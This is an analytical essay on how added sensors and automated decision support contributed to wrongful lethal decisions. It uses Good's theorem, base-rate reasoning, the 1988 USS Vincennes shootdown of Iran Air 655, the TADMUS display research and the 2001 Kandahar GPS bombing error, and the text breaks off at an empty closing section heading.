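# When richer sensing and automation made lethal judgments worse

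## Why more information and automation should help, and how they can fail

A lethal judgment is a decision to fire, or not to fire, at a particular person, vehicle, aircraft or building. The people who make it often cannot see the object directly. A ship's captain works from symbols on a display, and the officer who approves an air strike may have only drone video and an analyst's assessment sent from another country. Armed forces have spent heavily to improve what these people know and how fast they can act on it. Some of the money goes to richer sensing (more sensors, wider or longer coverage, or more data merged into one picture), and some goes to decision support systems, in which software merges data and proposes identifications, targets or weapons, while a person gives the order.

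Buyers of richer sensing and automation expect the people who use this equipment to kill more of the enemy and fewer of everyone else. They expect more value-conforming action, meaning action that matches the values set out in a force's rules and in the law of war, such as sparing civilians and friendly forces. Yet well-equipped forces have shot down an airliner, bombed a hospital and killed their own troops and aircrew (fratricide). The equipment may have contributed to those deaths or merely failed to prevent them. The general argument for the equipment is strong, and part of that argument is a theorem.

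### Good's theorem

In 1967 the British statistician I. J. Good published a short proof that a rational person never loses, in expectation, by accepting free information. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea back to an unpublished note by the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

Good's decision-maker has a list of possible acts and a list of hypotheses about the world. She gives each hypothesis a probability, and she gives each act a number, its utility, for how good it would be if a given hypothesis were true. She picks the act with the highest expected utility, the average of those numbers weighted by the probabilities. Now offer her an observation that costs nothing. If she declines, she must settle on one act for every way the world might be. If she accepts, she can choose a different act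 after each possible result, and nothing stops her from choosing the same act after all of them. With Eₖ for the possible results of the observation and Aⱼ for the acts, Good's inequality is:

Σₖ P(Eₖ) · maxⱼ U(Aⱼ | Eₖ) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ P(Eₖ) · U(Aⱼ | Eₖ)

The left side is the value of choosing after making the observation, and the right side is the value of choosing without it. They are equal only when the same act is best for every possible observation.

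An invented air-defence case illustrates the theorem. On a warship's display each aircraft is a track, the computer's record of one moving object, with a number, position, speed and identity label. Suppose the crew gives one track a 10% chance of being hostile, and suppose, for simplicity, that shooting down a civilian and failing to shoot at an attacker are equally bad. Without more information the crew should hold fire, and its chance of a mistake is 10%. Now suppose the crew can use IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio query that a friendly or civilian aircraft's transponder should answer, and that 90% of hostile aircraft and 5% of civilian aircraft stay silent. Silence then raises the chance that the aircraft is hostile to two in three, so firing becomes the better choice. The overall chance of a mistake falls to 5.5%, with 4.5% from shooting at silent civilians and 1% from not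 shooting at hostile aircraft that answer. If the query were much less reliable, the crew should hold fire whether or not the aircraft answered, and the chance of a mistake would stay at 10%.

Good's guarantee holds only on average. As Ahmed and Salow point out in *Don't Look Now*, a tip can still mislead the person who listens to it. If a crew shoots down an airliner after one misleading reading, that is not a counterexample to the guarantee, because the crew may have had bad luck with a source that was worth consulting.

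### Network-centric warfare

American planners of the 1990s reached a similar conclusion by different reasoning. Admiral William Owens, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted in his introduction to Johnson and Libicki's *Dominant Battlespace Knowledge* (1995) that sensors, communications and precision weapons would merge into a "system of systems". He expected American forces to pull ever further ahead of any opponent in understanding "everything of military significance" in the area of a fight.

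The best-known statement is *Network Centric Warfare*, a 1998 article by Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka in the US Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings*. They argued that the focus was moving from the platform, meaning the single ship, tank or aircraft, to the network that joins platforms, much as it had in American business. In a book with the same title a year later, Alberts, Garstka and Stein defined network centric warfare as a concept that generates "increased combat power by networking sensors, decision makers, and shooters".

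Cebrowski went on to direct a Pentagon office for such reforms, the Office of Force Transformation. In 2005 the office published *The Implementation of Network-Centric Warfare*, which gives the argument as a chain of four tenets. A robust network improves information sharing. Sharing improves the quality of the information and everyone's awareness of the situation. Shared awareness lets units coordinate themselves and speeds up command. Together, these changes "dramatically" increase mission effectiveness. The office called the tenets a working hypothesis. Its 2004 brochure, *Network-Centric Warfare*, had been less guarded. It states that networked forces outfight others, everything else being equal, and that a common picture reduces confusion about where friendly forces are, which is the claim most directly relevant to fratricide.

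Some officers objected. In *War Isn't A Rational Business*, a reply in *Proceedings*, Marine colonel Hammes read the 1998 article as a prediction of total battlefield dominance that relied on studies of companies. H. R. McMaster, then an Army lieutenant colonel, wanted the new sensors and networks, but in *Crack in the Foundation* (2003) he called the expectation of near-certainty in war a "dangerous fallacy". He noticed that a Pentagon paper on future operations first described enemies as adaptive and hard to predict, then treated them as "a system of nodes and linkages" that American forces would come to understand.

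The advocates had partly anticipated this. Owens granted that war would stay chaotic and promised only that his side would face less fog than its opponent. Alberts and colleagues argued that units with poor information still do better when they share an understanding of what they know and do not know than in "isolated ignorance". That reply is sensible and similar to Good's.

Under the theorem, better information gives a decision-maker more of whatever she values. But the definition from Alberts and colleagues lists combat power, speed, tempo, lethality and survivability, and not the ability to tell civilians from combatants. A network could improve everything on that list while the number of people killed by mistake stayed the same or rose.

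### How the conditions fail in combat

Good's proof is valid, so if more information makes choices worse on average, at least one of the proof's assumptions has failed. Four assumptions matter most here: getting and using the information takes no time, money or other resources; the decision-maker has a correct model of the source, including how often it is wrong and in which direction; she can process everything she receives; and her goals don't change between looking and acting.

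Ahmed and Salow stress that "free" information takes no time and forgoes no opportunity, as well as costing no money. For a crew with four minutes to decide about an approaching aircraft, every extra query uses up part of the four minutes. Better sensors can give the crew more time by detecting the aircraft further out, but a force may not use the extra time to take more care. The Office of Force Transformation's booklet lists "compress decision timelines" among its principles, and a staff that wants to go faster can save time by cutting back target vetting, the check before a strike that the intelligence about a target is accurate and current. Alberts and colleagues answered that a network lets commanders speed up but does not force them to, and they conceded that speed can be harmful. They are right about the network, but an organisation that rewards speed may in effect force commanders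 to act faster.

A wrong model of the source does more damage than delay, because the person who holds it feels better informed. Good's theorem calculates expected value from the decision-maker's own probabilities. If those are wrong, consulting the source can make her results worse even though it seems worthwhile to her. In the invented IFF example, if 30% of civilian aircraft fail to answer but the crew still believes the figure is 5%, the crew will fire as before when an aircraft doesn't answer. Its chance of a mistake is then 28%, nearly three times what it would have been with the IFF set switched off.

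Automation bias is relying too much on automated output, either by following bad advice or by missing problems the machine did not flag. Algorithm aversion is the reverse, rejecting automated advice that is better than one's own judgment. In mode confusion, which researchers have studied in airline cockpits, an operator makes an error because they believe the machine is in one mode or setting when it is in another. The number on the screen may then be accurate but refer to something other than what the operator thinks.

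Ahmed and Salow describe a case in which looking misleads even a flawless reasoner. A clock has one hand, no markings and sixty possible positions, and an observer can place the hand only to within one position either side. If it points at 53, she learns only that it points at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those three are even, so she now leans towards "even", which is wrong. Wherever the hand points, looking will push her towards the wrong answer on odd or even, and she can know this in advance. Philosophers dispute whether this is the right account of blurry perception, and few military questions have this structure. The example therefore matters mainly as a warning that a sensor can be accurate and still too coarse for the question at hand.

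Real crews can also process only so much information. Information overload is the point at which added information makes a decision worse because people cannot process it in the time they have, and psychologists have looked for that point in the laboratory. The planners saw this danger and, in the same Office of Force Transformation booklet, told forces to reduce their own information needs, "especially in volume". More information can also harm decisions in subtler ways. Ahmed and Salow cite work by the economist John Geanakoplos, who showed in 1989 that Good's result can break down when people take signals at face value, forget, think wishfully or cling to what they already believed. Clinging to earlier beliefs is close to confirmation bias, which is reading new evidence as support for what one already believes. For someone who does this, another hour of video does more harm than good,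 because it will make him surer whatever it shows.

Goals can also change along the way. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, note that the standard guarantees that more information helps assume agents with fixed options and settled values. A crew that sets out to identify an aircraft can, within minutes, start trying to defeat it. Institutions can change in the same way, as when commanders buy precise weapons and persistent surveillance to spare bystanders, then approve strikes in crowded places that they would once have refused.

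London and Mohseni add that more information can fail to help because other people respond when someone acquires it, a problem the economist Jack Hirshleifer identified in 1971. An enemy who knows that drones are overhead may move in among civilians or imitate their behaviour, which makes the drone footage less reliable.

### Two calculations

People easily misjudge a source when they neglect the base rate, which is the share of real targets among everything observed. Suppose a surveillance system follows 10,000 tracks, of which 20 are hostile, and its detector catches 95% of the hostile tracks and mislabels 2% of the rest. It will flag 19 hostile tracks, along with 2% of the other 9,980, which is about 200 false alarms, meaning harmless objects that a person or system labels as targets. An operator who has heard that the detector catches 95% of enemies may take any flagged track for an almost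 certain enemy, when the chance is actually 19 in 219, or about 9%.

Now widen the coverage to 100,000 tracks, with the same 20 hostile among them.

| Tracks observed | Hostile | True alarms | False alarms | Chance that a flagged track is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20 | 19 | about 200 | about 9% |
| 100,000 | 20 | 19 | about 2,000 | about 1% |

The detector is as accurate as before, but the extra coverage has added about 1,800 harmless objects to the list of suspects and no enemies, because there were no more to find. To keep the alarms as trustworthy as they were, the engineers would have to cut the rate at which the detector mislabels harmless objects from 2% to 0.2%.

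A defender of wide coverage can fairly object that new areas usually contain new enemies. If the number of hostile tracks also rose tenfold, each alarm would be as likely to be right as before, though the crew would still have 2,000 false ones to check. Even an alarm with a 1% chance of being right is informative, since the chance before the alarm was one in 5,000. A person who knows the base rate will treat the alarm as a reason to look harder, whereas the deaths come from treating it as an identification.

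The other calculation concerns reports that repeat each other. In its odds form, Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, multiplies the prior odds that an object is hostile by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the report would be if the object were hostile than if it were harmless. Suppose the prior odds that a vehicle is hostile are 1 to 100, and a report arrives with a likelihood ratio of 20. The new odds are 20 to 100, a probability of about 17%. Few rules for protecting civilians would permit a strike at that probability. But suppose the same report arrives again by another route and the staff mistakes it for independent confirmation. They multiply by 20 again and get 400 to 100, or 80%. A third arrival would raise the figure to almost 99%, even though all three reports came from one observation by one observer.

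Networks make it easy to mistake one report for several. A radar operator's guess can reach a commander directly, then through a neighbouring unit, and then in an analyst's summary. The Office of Force Transformation wanted users of information to supply it as well, "responsible for posting information without delay", and wanted the network to carry both raw and processed data. Unless each message keeps a record of its origin, the commander cannot tell whether three reports came from three observers or one. With a shared display, every screen can also carry the same wrong label, leaving nobody with a different picture that might expose the error.

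### What "worse" means

All of this shows that richer sensing and automation can make lethal judgments worse. Whether they did in a particular case depends on the definition of "worse".

"Worse" can mean worse than the same crew would have done without the added input. Recordings and testimony can support this causal claim if they show that the crew acted on the input, that the input was wrong or misread, and that the crew's other information would have supported the opposite judgment. Nobody can rerun the event, so the answer is always partly a reconstruction.

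"Worse" can also mean worse than the judgment of another crew with plainer equipment. Sometimes a second ship or aircraft observed the same object and its crew judged it correctly. These comparisons are vivid but are weaker evidence than they seem, because the two crews will also have differed in training, position, and how much danger they thought they were in.

"Worse" can also mean more wrongful decisions per thousand lethal judgments across a whole force, counting both killings of the wrong people and failures to fire at real attackers. This rate can fall while the number of people killed by mistake rises. Suppose a new system cuts wrongful shootings from four per thousand decisions to one, but makes decisions so easy that the force makes ten times as many. There would then be ten wrongful shootings for every four before.

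A collection of disasters cannot by itself establish how often richer sensing and automation make lethal judgments worse. Boards of inquiry investigate when a crew shoots down an airliner, but seldom when the same display helps a crew recognise one and hold fire, so we can count the failures but not the total number of decisions. Comparisons with poorly equipped forces are even weaker. Modern sensors and computers keep recordings, while a mistaken shot by a force without them may leave little evidence beyond the dead and some conflicting memories. This makes advanced equipment seem responsible for a larger share of errors than it is. A well-documented disaster can show, step by step, how an error happened and whether the extra input contributed to it.

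The claim that better technology would have prevented a given disaster is also a counterfactual and needs the same kind of support. Its proponents have to name the missing input and show that it would have arrived in time and that the people making the decision would have believed it.

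## USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, the most advanced air-defence system then at sea, and its radar tracked the airliner correctly from take-off until the missiles hit. But the officers who fired believed an Iranian F-14 fighter was diving towards them.

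Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the military inquiry. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains his findings and the comments of two senior officers who reviewed them, General George Crist of Central Command and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The ship's computers had recorded the radar's measurements and most of the buttons operators pressed, so Fogarty could compare what the crew remembered with the data available on their consoles.

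### What Aegis showed its crew

Aegis links a long-range radar to missile launchers and to computers that can follow many aircraft at once. The crew ran it from the combat information center, a darkened room inside the ship. Captain Will Rogers and his senior officers faced four 42-inch-square screens that showed a map with a symbol for each tracked object. A line on the symbol showed the object's direction and speed, and an operator could add a short typed label.

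The large screens could not show current altitude. To find it, an operator had to select the track at a console, which the crew called "hooking" it, and read a small text panel that also listed the track's number, identity, course, speed, range and IFF reply. The panel gave altitude as a number, so anyone who wanted to know whether an aircraft was climbing or descending had to remember one reading and compare it with a later one.

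The crew also had to work out what kind of aircraft they were tracking from IFF replies, airline timetables, intelligence reports and the radio. Aegis radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one, and Crowe pointed out that the Navy had never advertised the system as able to identify aircraft types. Until they identified an aircraft, the crew followed a standing order to label every track that started in Iran "unknown assumed enemy".

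That order fitted the base rate poorly. More than a thousand airliners crossed the Gulf every week. Bandar Abbas, where the flight took off, served both military and civilian aircraft, and had ten civilian flights scheduled that Sunday under six flight numbers. Iranian F-14s had been flying about one patrol a day from there, besides other military flights. But the crews' own experience led them to expect military aircraft. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the Gulf had radioed challenges to 150 aircraft, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners. Crews seldom challenged airliners they recognised, so the aircraft they remembered challenging were mostly military.

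### The seven minutes before the missiles hit

The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Iran and Iraq were at war, and both were attacking merchant ships in the Gulf. An Iraqi aircraft had hit the frigate USS Stark by mistake in May 1987, and the Navy had since told its captains that they did not have to be shot at before firing. Iran had just moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence officers had warned of trouble over the 4 July weekend. On the morning of 3 July, Iranian gunboats fired at or near the ship's helicopter. Rogers pursued the gunboats and opened fire on them at 10:13 local time.

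Flight 655 took off for Dubai at 10:17, 27 minutes late. The table lists the altitudes recorded on the ship's tapes alongside what the crew was doing at the time.

| Local time | Distance (nautical miles) | Recorded altitude (feet) | In the combat information center |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 | 900 | An operator labels the track "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 10:20 | 34 | 6,160 | The identification supervisor reports a possible F-14 |
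| 10:21 | 29 | 7,000 | Rogers's air-warfare adviser asks the task force commander to agree to firing at 20 miles |
| 10:22 | 20 | 10,000 | Rogers decides to wait |
| 10:23 | 15 | 11,000 | Operators begin to report a descent |
| 10:24:05 | about 11 | above 12,370 | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 10:24:43 | 8 | 13,500 | The first missile hits |

The F-14 label came from an IFF (identification friend or foe) reply in Mode II, code 1100, which the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s. Civilian and military aircraft both reply in Mode III, but Mode II is military, and the maker of the Airbus had never delivered one equipped for it. The supervisor's IFF set accepted replies only from a chosen distance, set by a range gate that did not follow the aircraft. He placed the gate over the runway when he selected the airliner there on his display, and he left it in place for almost 90 seconds.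 As the airliner flew on, he kept reading replies from the area around the airfield. The weather was carrying signals unusually far that day, and Fogarty thought that a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas had probably sent the Mode II reply.

This was mode confusion, because the supervisor believed the set was receiving signals from the aircraft he had selected when it was receiving them from an airfield. The Aegis computer, which matched IFF replies to tracks, recorded only a Mode III reply from the airliner, code 6760, for the whole flight. But the supervisor's indicator was separate from that record, and nothing alerted him to the discrepancy.

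He announced the F-14 over the ship's internal voice circuit. Another operator typed "F-14" beside the symbol on the large screen, and an officer radioed the identification to the task force commander. Several people also believed that the ship's signals-intelligence room had reported an F-14, which would have counted as a second source. Fogarty thought the room probably had raised the first alert, but the operator there denied it. Either way, most of those who heard "F-14" through several channels were hearing repeated reports of a single reply from the wrong place.

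The crew did look for other explanations. The supervisor checked the airline timetable when the track first appeared and found no match. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a history by the director of the Navy's historical command, attributes this to the dark room, a difference in time zones and the flight's late departure. At 10:21 an officer who had watched the altitude rise jumped up and told Rogers that the track was a "possible" commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard. Someone in the room had therefore raised the correct answer, based on Aegis data, about three minutes before Rogers fired.

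Radio warnings did not establish the aircraft's identity. Cox counts seven on the military distress frequency, where the Navy did not expect airliners to answer, and three on the international one. They addressed an "unidentified aircraft" by its course and speed, and Fogarty judged that a pilot could not be sure which aircraft the ship meant. The airliner's pilot was busy with his climb and air traffic control, and was probably not monitoring the distress frequency.

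The Vincennes could not easily listen to air traffic control. American ships in the Gulf had one suitable radio each, which they kept on the distress frequency, and retuning it could take an hour. A second radio is the piece of equipment that would most plausibly have prevented the deaths. The control tower cleared the pilot to Dubai before take-off, so the information needed to identify the flight was available in time. But a signal from the runway might not have reached the ship clearly, and a radio operator who heard it would still have had to persuade colleagues who had already passed over the suggestion that the plane was an airliner.

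The reports of a descent came last. Fogarty found that Rogers received correct altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 miles away, at 10:23:45. Then the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who helped to maintain the air picture, began calling out a falling altitude whenever there was a gap on the circuit, and by the end he was shouting. His panel showed a steady climb. Rogers's air-warfare adviser had the same figure on his own panel but passed on the false report without checking it. He told the investigators, "Data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people."

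Rogers was watching the boats. One of his two guns had jammed at 10:20, and the ship had turned so hard at 30 knots to aim the other that books and loose equipment fell across the room. He had known of the aircraft for three minutes and 40 seconds when he decided to fire. The tapes also show how hurried the crew had become, with one operator asking for a missile-guidance radar more than twenty times before a colleague finished the steps to authorise it.

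### The reuse of track number 4474

The reported descent puzzled Crowe more than any other mistake in the case. One possible explanation is how ships share tracks. Each ship on Link 11, the Navy's data link, assigns track numbers from its own block, so that everyone on the link can refer to an aircraft by the same number. In 1991 and 1992 Kristen Dotterway, an Air Force captain studying at the Naval Postgraduate School, interviewed Rogers about what happened to the airliner's track number. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992) gives his account.

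1. The Vincennes detected the airliner, and Aegis gave it the number 4474, from the ship's own block.
2. The frigate USS Sides detected the same aircraft and reported it over the link as 4131, which was not in the Sides's block.
3. The Aegis computer matched the two reports, adopted 4131 for the airliner and released 4474 for reuse. It did this automatically and gave the operators no alert.
4. Over the Gulf of Oman, more than 100 miles away, the destroyer USS Spruance happened to give 4474 to an American A-6 attack jet. When the British destroyer HMS Manchester joined the link, that track came with it onto the Vincennes's displays.
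5. With the airliner about 20 miles away, Rogers asked, "What is 4474 doing?" An operator typed the number on a keypad instead of hooking the symbol on the screen.
6. The panel showed the A-6, and the answer came back that the aircraft was at 12,000 feet, descending, at 459 knots.

Fogarty's tapes confirm much of this. The airliner's track number changed from 4474 to 4131 within about a minute. At 10:21 the Manchester transmitted 4474 as a friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman. At 10:22 an operator aboard the Vincennes hooked 4474 for five seconds, when it was at a range of 110 miles, an altitude of 11,900 feet and a speed of 448 knots. The investigators listed these events but drew no conclusion from them. They did rule out a "track crossover", in which two aircraft would have carried the number 4131 at once. That finding does not contradict Rogers's explanation, because the number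 reused for a second aircraft was 4474.

The question and the answer, however, come from Rogers's interviews with Dotterway, which began more than three years after the event. Dotterway tried to test his account against the altitudes crew members remembered. She plotted 18 recollections from 12 people against the recorded climb. Most recollections from the first minutes were within 2,000 feet of it, but most from the last two minutes were well below it, by as much as 7,000 feet. She took the pattern as evidence that the crew had been reading data from two aircraft, and concluded that stress had mattered less than Fogarty thought. Cox presents the mix-up as fact.

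That goes further than the evidence allows. Some operators did remember a descent at about 20 miles, which fits the mix-up well. But several remembered altitudes of around 7,800 feet in the final minute, and the one recorded check of track 4474 showed 11,900 feet. The A-6's track also disappeared from the computer forty seconds after that check, so it was gone by about the time the false altitudes began to reach Rogers. The coordinator who insisted most on the descent told investigators that he had noticed the change of number while the aircraft was more than 30 miles away.

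Fogarty had other explanations for the low altitude figures. The coordinator may have misread his panel and called out the range, which was decreasing, as altitude. One supervisor's memory of 7,800 feet matched the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missile struck, as the plane fell. The reused track number could have first led the crew to believe the aircraft was descending, but it probably did not sustain that belief.

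Of that morning's errors, this one most clearly depended on networking and automation. A crew that numbered its own tracks by hand would have kept calling the airliner 4474. The error also depended on hurried reading, since the panel for the A-6 would have shown a friendly aircraft 110 miles away.

### The comparison with USS Sides

The crew of the Sides, a smaller ship without Aegis about 18 miles from the Vincennes, tracked the same airliner. In Cox's account, the captain of the Sides, Commander David Carlson, pointed a missile-guidance radar at the aircraft. A fighter pilot would probably have detected the radar and reacted, but the aircraft kept climbing steadily and gave off none of the radar signals of an F-14. Carlson concluded that it was an airliner but didn't say so over the radio because he assumed that the Vincennes, with Aegis, had better information.

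The 1988 evidence supports the argument against richer sensing less clearly than this account does. In the account, the captain of the plainer ship was right, and the advanced system's reputation kept him quiet. According to the U.S. Department of Defense report, Carlson judged the aircraft to be no threat because its path would not bring it close to the Sides, because of what F-14s could do against ships, and because it gave off no radar signals and resembled earlier flights. Those are mostly reasons for thinking that an F-14 would not attack his ship. An operator on the Sides did recognise the airliner from its altitude and Mode III code, and remembered telling the ship's tactical action officer, who did not remember hearing it. A case study from the U.S. Naval Institute adds that Carlson learned of his specialists' identification only after the airliner had come down. On both ships, someone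 identified the flight correctly, but the captain did not act on it.

The crews also faced different situations. Unlike the Vincennes, the Sides was not firing at gunboats or turning hard at 30 knots. The airliner was crossing the Sides's path but heading straight for the Vincennes. The Sides's own crew also had no false Mode II reply to account for. On the points that mattered most, altitude and the Mode III code, the two ships had nearly the same information. Aegis did not give Rogers worse data than Carlson had, and swapping the ships' radars would not have removed the gunfight or the misplaced range gate.

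The comparison is better evidence about the effect of Aegis's reputation. Rear Admiral Anthony Less, the task force commander, approved the engagement from his flagship, where he had no working data link and could not check the identification. Fogarty listed confidence in Aegis among Less's reasons for agreeing. Less and Carlson were the two people outside the Vincennes best placed to object, and each had deferred, at least in part, to the ship with the better equipment. In that respect, richer sensing on one ship probably weakened the judgment of the force as a whole, although the data were accurate.

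No one can know whether a message from Carlson would have changed the outcome. The Vincennes announced its intention to fire about three minutes beforehand, which left time for a short message. Rogers had been willing to hold fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away. But he had not acted on an earlier suggestion that it was an airliner, and he thought Carlson's ship was less capable than his own.

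### The dispute over blame

The first official account was wrong on almost every important point. Crowe told the public the aircraft had been diving at more than 500 miles an hour, outside the air corridor, while sending electronic signals characteristic of an F-14. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared these statements with Fogarty's findings that the airliner had been climbing at a lower speed, inside its corridor, and had sent no military signals.

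Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that people had misread accurate data. He wrote that if Rogers had relied only on the ship's computers, he "might not have engaged". On this view, more reliance on automation might have saved the airliner. The crew's failure was close to the reverse of automation bias, because they trusted what they told one another over the computer data.

Fogarty brought in a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain the misreading. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", an acute form of confirmation bias in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts new information to fit a story he already believes. The coordinator had heard that the aircraft was an F-14, knew it was approaching and ignoring warnings, and would have expected an attacking F-14 to descend. This accounts well for his shouting that the aircraft was descending while his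 panel showed it climbing, but the specialists reached the Gulf after the formal hearings had closed and could not test their interpretation.

The two reviewing officers disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. Crist thought the final report of it "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that any single correction would have changed the outcome. He argued that without the F-14 label, the track would have remained "assumed hostile", and that an aircraft at 13,000 feet was still low enough to attack the ship. He probably underrated the label. The Vincennes had identified the aircraft to Less as an F-14 when he approved the engagement, and he might have asked more questions about an unknown aircraft.

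Some people disputed that Aegis was free of fault. Time reported suspicions in Washington that officials had leaked the finding of human error to protect Aegis, on which the Navy's carrier groups depended. A more substantial objection comes from human factors, the study of how equipment fits the people who use it. A system can work as designed and still make particular mistakes easy. Examples of such designs include an IFF gate that stays behind without warning, a track number that changes without an alert, and a main screen that doesn't show altitude.

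The official report contains much of the evidence for that reply. Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider showing altitude on the large screens and making the gate follow the hooked track. After seeing a mock-up of the displays, Crowe wanted a way to separate crucial information from the rest and suggested marking aircraft as "ascending" or "descending". He still held that no culpable conduct had occurred and that the system had performed as designed, but his request for design changes is hard to reconcile with blaming the error on stress alone.

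Fogarty also found that the Navy had built its tools for telling friend from enemy mainly for the open ocean, and that its weapons could "reach further and often react more quickly than sensors can evaluate". With an airfield 47 miles away, Aegis could not provide the long warning time that was one of its main advantages. Cox notes that the Chief of Naval Operations had objected to sending an Aegis cruiser into the Gulf. Crowe defended the decision because no other ship was as capable against Iran's shore-based Silkworm missiles.

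Other critics blamed Rogers. The Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes* reported on Carlson's September 1989 article in the Naval Institute's magazine, in which he said that officers in the area called the ship "Robo Cruiser" and that restraint "was not her long suit". Cox gives details that support Carlson's criticism. Rogers had lobbied for a more active role. His squadron commander had already ordered him back once that morning after he moved towards the strait. When his helicopter reported gunfire, Rogers returned at full speed and crossed into Iranian waters, against standing orders. Less did not know where the ship was when he allowed Rogers to open fire on the boats. The boats' crews had probably fired at the helicopter as a warning.

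If the critics are right, Rogers created much of the pressure that the official account used to excuse his crew. Without the gunfight, he could have given the aircraft more attention, and its approach would have seemed less like part of an Iranian attack. His defenders can point to Crowe's view that the Iranians began the fight, and to Rogers's decision to hold fire at 20 miles, which a reckless captain might not have made. But that decision came in the last two minutes, and the critics object to his conduct in the hours before.

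The critics' explanation is compatible with the human-factors one. The gunfight left Rogers dependent on spoken summaries, and the displays made those summaries easy to get wrong. The decision to pursue the boats probably contributed more than the displays, which might well have been good enough for a crew with time to check them.

### The Navy tests new displays

After the shootdown the Navy set up a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS. Navy laboratories in San Diego and Orlando ran it, one working mainly on displays and the other on training. They built a six-station simulator that imitated the consoles of an Aegis combat information center, and had teams work through scenarios with ambiguous aircraft and little time. In an early analysis, the researchers examined errors from ten team runs and used the typical ones to decide what a better display should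 do.

The new displays drew on studies of how experienced people make decisions in practice. They tend to recognise a familiar pattern or build a story that explains the evidence, and seldom compare a full list of options. A display based on these findings should bring together the evidence about one aircraft, including evidence that does not fit the favoured story. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes a prototype with six modules, meant to present combined data and reduce how much the officers had to keep in mind.

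A later experiment compared separate groups of teams over several combat scenarios. Eight teams of six people used the ordinary simulator as a control group, while other teams used the prototype. The researchers measured mental stress, among other things, and asked how useful the teams found the system for making decisions. Because the team makes the decision, the control group's sample size is eight rather than 48. An experiment of that size can detect a large improvement in performance but would easily miss a modest one. It also cannot reveal much about very rare errors such as shooting down an airliner.

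In another experiment from this line of research, training significantly changed how well teams performed, but the results did not show conclusively that the level of stress made a difference. This is weak evidence against Fogarty's emphasis on stress, because no laboratory can make people believe they are about to be killed.

A better display would have helped Rogers more than his adviser. Rogers was watching the large screen and did not normally use the text panel, so a mark on the large screen showing that the aircraft was climbing could have contradicted what he was hearing. His adviser already had the altitude on his console but did not look at it. Later improvements have not ended such errors. In 2024 another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down an American fighter.

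## Mode confusion and the misdirected bomb near Kandahar, 2001

The identification supervisor on the Vincennes read a genuine signal from the wrong place because his equipment was not pointed where he thought it was. In Afghanistan thirteen years later, an American airman made a similar mistake with a GPS receiver and directed a 2,000-pound bomb onto his own position. This case is easier to follow than the Vincennes because it involved one man, one small screen and one set of coordinates.

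### The strike at Shawali Kowt

In late 2001 teams of US Army Special Forces fought alongside Afghan militias against the Taliban and relied on aircraft for most of their firepower. Captain Jason Amerine's team of 12 accompanied Hamid Karzai, whom Afghan delegates meeting in Germany were about to choose as interim leader. On 4 December the team and Karzai's fighters took a bridge near the village of Shawali Kowt, north of Kandahar. Lieutenant Colonel David Fox had joined them with a small headquarters. The next morning, the headquarters' Air Force controllers were directing strikes on Taliban positions across the river.

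In Frontline's *friendly fire*, a collection of interviews with the officers involved, Fox described the target as a cave entrance two and a half to three kilometres to the south. F-18s marked it with lasers and dropped two bombs, which fell a little short. The controllers then turned to a B-52 carrying a GPS-guided bomb, the Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM). At about 9:30 the JDAM exploded among the Americans and their Afghan allies.

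An explanation appeared the following March. Loeb (2002), in *'Friendly Fire' Deaths Traced to Dead Battery*, a report for the Washington Post, gave this sequence from an unnamed senior defence official:

1. The controller used a handheld GPS receiver to calculate the Taliban position for a Navy F/A-18, in degrees, minutes and seconds.
2. The B-52's crew needed the position in decimal degrees, so he calculated it again in that format and recorded it.
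3. The receiver's battery died, and he replaced it.
4. The receiver came back on showing the coordinates of its own location, as its makers had programmed it to do.
5. He took these for the target's coordinates and passed them to the B-52.

The Los Angeles Times' *The U.S. Bomb That Nearly Killed Karzai* gave the same cause three days later, adding that the airman had not re-entered the target's coordinates after the battery change. Fox later named a different device, a Viper laser target designator. The two devices may have been parts of one set-up, since a laser can measure the distance to a target and a GPS receiver can supply the starting point for calculating the target's position.

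The bomb killed three Americans, and flying glass cut Karzai's face. The number of Afghan dead is less certain than the cause. The Pentagon at first counted only five or six. Afghan fighters and Karzai's brother told the Los Angeles Times that about 25 had died, and a Central Command spokesman said he had no reason to challenge them. Frontline put the figure at 23 or more, and Amerine thought he had lost about 27. The higher figures are more credible because they came from people who knew the dead, and Central Command admitted it had no good numbers of its own.

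The journalist Hunter Keeter reported that Central Command and the Air Force formed a team to review the strike. General Tommy Franks, who ran the war, told Frontline that the review was unfinished, and Central Command does not appear to have published a final report. The battery explanation therefore rests on officials who spoke anonymously and on Fox's later account. The officials and Fox agree on the main point, though they may all have heard it from the same internal inquiry.

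The official who spoke to Loeb called the error "an understandable mistake under the stress of operations" and blamed poor training in how the equipment worked. Fox's recollections support poor training more than stress. He said that the most experienced controller was asleep after a long shift and that the two on duty were new. The battle had died down, the remaining Taliban fire was intermittent and inaccurate, and the target was a cave, so the controllers could have spent another minute checking the coordinates with little risk.

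### Why precision made the error deadlier

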